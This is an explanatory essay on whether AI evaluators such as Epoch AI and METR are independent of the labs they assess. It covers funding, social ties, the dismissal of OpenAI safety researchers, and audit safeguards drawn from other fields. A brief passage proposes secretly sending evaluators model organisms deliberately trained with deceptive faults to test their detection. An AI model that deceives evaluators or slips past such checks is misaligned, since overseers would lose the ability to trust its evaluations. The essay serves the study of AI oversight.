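Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with secret answers, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions.

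Epoch AI's contract prevented it from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards, and one of Epoch AI's leaders admitted that the organization should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the benchmark's problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model with less computing power, and Epoch AI used a somewhat different set of problems. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but outsiders couldn't check, and they discussed the benchmark for the first weeks without knowing they had a reason to check.

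Epoch AI now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project. It still works for OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. Its public list includes such clients but may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. The list also leaves out what clients pay, so readers can't tell from it how much Epoch AI depends on income from OpenAI.

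### How METR's rules have tightened

METR has gone further by refusing all payment from AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was willing to take donations from frontier laboratory employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Its *Why donate?* page now rules out any donation made by frontier laboratory employees or at their direction.

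This rule now means that METR is turning down a share of what may become one of the largest sources of donations for AI safety. If 2,800 Anthropic employees each have $10 million, as the highest estimate at the time of the share listing suggested, 1% of their money would be $280 million. METR relies instead on foundations, pooled funds and individuals outside the laboratories, with additional support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract from the EU's AI Office.

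METR accepts free tokens and describes the amount as significant. The earlier appeal listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. Giving up the tokens would probably harm METR's research more than help its independence, since it can't study a model without using it. But METR could buy the tokens it uses for general research and engineering, or at least publish their value, as MATS does.

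METR also asks its staff to disclose conflicts of interest, and its reports are supposed to mention any that it couldn't remove. METR (2026) lets staff criticise a laboratory on specific points, such as a component missing from its safety policy, but its confidentiality policy asks them to avoid sweeping statements. As a result, some staff probably sound milder in public than they feel.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

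In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier laboratories embed outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not play this role, for four main reasons.

Gyges considers METR's personal ties to AI companies the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that hosts staff from the laboratories. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

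Gyges also considers METR far too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands. Gyges's financial objection is to the free tokens and some indirect links through donors. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has largely stopped taking Coefficient Giving's money, but Gyges notes that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along but concedes there is no proof. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes.

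In May, METR found that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate, and in November it suggested that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have published either finding. The November finding came after Gyges predicted that METR would be too close to Anthropic to be useful, so it is a fair test of that prediction. METR may still have softened or omitted other findings, and it has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims.

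An independent group can examine a laboratory much larger than itself, as auditors do with their clients, by checking a sample. METR needed only about half a year of one person's work to answer one question in its study of research speed, though it would need many more people to watch everything Anthropic does.

The social ties are harder to dismiss. Very few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have friends, former colleagues or partners at the laboratories. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave nobody to evaluate the models. METR could still apply such a rule to the few people who approve the final conclusions, and could rent an office elsewhere.

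Gyges is right about METR's lack of power. METR can't force Anthropic to show it anything or to change a decision, and METR wrote of its own risk assessment in early 2026 that it "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Gyges and METR therefore disagree less than the essay's title suggests. METR gives the public information it wouldn't otherwise have, but this is much less than the comparison with bank supervisors implied.

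### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside researchers also need the laboratory's employees to be willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged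 colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company does need to protect secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited, and a well-meaning employee may still share too much. But the effect on outside research could be much the same whoever is right. An engineer who isn't sure which answers could get them fired will give an evaluator short ones. This would be a serious loss, because interviews are among the most valuable things evaluators get from a laboratory.

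OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of its embedded assessors a month later. An agreement between a company and an evaluator should list the subjects that employees may discuss and promise that nobody will be punished for discussing them. If an employee is unsure whether a subject is allowed, a named person at the company could decide within a day, and the evaluator could publish how often that person refused.

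### Which safeguards would work for AI?

Suppose that an evaluator has a contract worth €5 million a year, and that a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Honesty then costs the evaluator an average of

$$(0.9 - 0.6) \times 5 = 1.5$$

or €1.5 million. A central pool doesn't change this if the company still chooses who gets the money. Random assignment does, because the evaluator's chance of getting the next job no longer depends on its last report. If the company went on paying the fee directly, however, it could punish a harsh report by paying late or disputing the bill. Pooled payment and random assignment therefore work much better together.

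Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, yet it pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it could easily do without the fee. A more important conflict of interest is its partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses, which an unfavorable evaluation could harm.

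The other parts of the Gujarat experiment are harder to copy.

| In Gujarat | For frontier models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A central pool paid the auditors | A compulsory levy on developers | Someone has to set the levy and run the pool |
| A lottery assigned auditors to plants | A public body draws the evaluator for each routine test | Few evaluators have the same skills |
| Engineers repeated some measurements | A second evaluator repeats part of the work | Both may miss the same fault |
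| Accurate auditors earned more | Evaluators earn more for finding planted faults | Natural faults may look different |

Choosing evaluators by lottery works only if they are interchangeable. A lottery would suit a standard hacking test, which several organisations can run. It would make little sense for choosing between Apollo, which tests for scheming, and Goodfire, which studies a model's internal activity. But a lottery could still be used to choose who gives the second opinion.

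The repeat measurements may have been essential, because they gave the regulator accurate results to compare the audits with. For deception in a frontier model, the nearest substitute is a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. The public body could occasionally send evaluators one without telling them it was a test, and stop using those who missed too many faults. A laboratory could still punish an evaluator by answering its questions slowly and incompletely. Neither pooling nor a lottery prevents that, so evaluators would also need a legal right to information.

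Open-ended research can't be assigned by lottery, because nobody can assign a theorist an idea. Pooled payment still works well for this kind of research, and the Alignment Project already uses it.

Published redactions help readers decide how far to trust a study, but they don't reveal studies that were never published. Medicine addresses this problem with registries, where researchers describe a trial before it starts. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed in those years, but it is unlikely that treatments suddenly became so much worse.

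A registry for studies of frontier models could list each study's question, its funders and the company's rights over the text. Studies should be registered before anyone sees the data, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company could otherwise look at the results first and register only the convenient studies. Someone also has to check the disclosures. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people whom the company has funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. The comparison is rough, since some of those people may have published nothing and others several papers, but the researchers also found many individual cases of missing disclosures.

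**Limits on job moves** have to be lighter in alignment research than in medicine. If someone who left OpenAI had to wait 48 months before evaluating its models, most of what they knew would be out of date. American heart associations have a more suitable rule, which lets an expert with ties to a relevant company, including a competitor, discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. A former OpenAI employee could likewise explain how the company trains its models and leave the verdict to others. The rule should be stricter for evaluators who start discussing a job with the company under evaluation. They should tell their employer the same day and stop working on the case, which would leave the team one person short for a few weeks.

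### Governments and donors as paymasters

An institute that refuses industry money still depends on other funders. Lundh's review gives some support for preferring public and charitable funders, because the studies they paid for were less favourable to the products tested than industry-funded studies were. But those funders usually had nothing to gain from a drug's success, whereas governments that want to lead the world in AI have a stake in the industry's success.

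When cattle in Britain began to die of BSE, or mad cow disease, in the 1980s, the agriculture ministry was responsible both for promoting farming and for the safety of meat. The official inquiry, which reported in 2000, found that the ministry had restricted information about the disease in early 1987, largely because of worries about exports and politics. Later, the government was so anxious to prevent an overreaction that its reassurances misled the public. The inquiry didn't think ministers had lied, since they believed the risk to people was remote. By the time the inquiry reported, Britain had already moved food safety to a separate agency.

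An AI institute inside a ministry that also wants data centres and investment could come under the same pressure. Governments can also interfere more directly, as the White House did when it interrupted the British institute's access to new models. Public money isn't a sufficient safeguard either. In the trials Kaplan and Irvin studied, it evidently didn't stop researchers from presenting their results too favourably before they had to register their trials.

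A single donor can be just as powerful, and the donor's interests may be harder to see. METR's donation page bars money from employees of frontier laboratories but doesn't mention investors in those laboratories. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose long-standing donor Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. Someone in that position gains financially if Anthropic does well, but may also give because they fear AI and expect alarming results. No one can predict whether such a donor would influence an institute, or in which direction. AEF-1 does little to help because, as Bak-Coleman points out, it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An institute could close this gap by asking its large donors to declare their AI investments and publishing the answers.

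An institute that studies a laboratory is safer taking public or charitable money than that laboratory's money, but only if the funder has no large stake in the result and can't stop publication. Sarma and colleagues want several kinds of institutions, including universities, governments and international partnerships, to be able to check influential AI forecasts. The same arrangement would protect alignment research. A British minister might be able to delay an embarrassing finding about a model, but would have no power over a German university or an American nonprofit that had run the same test.
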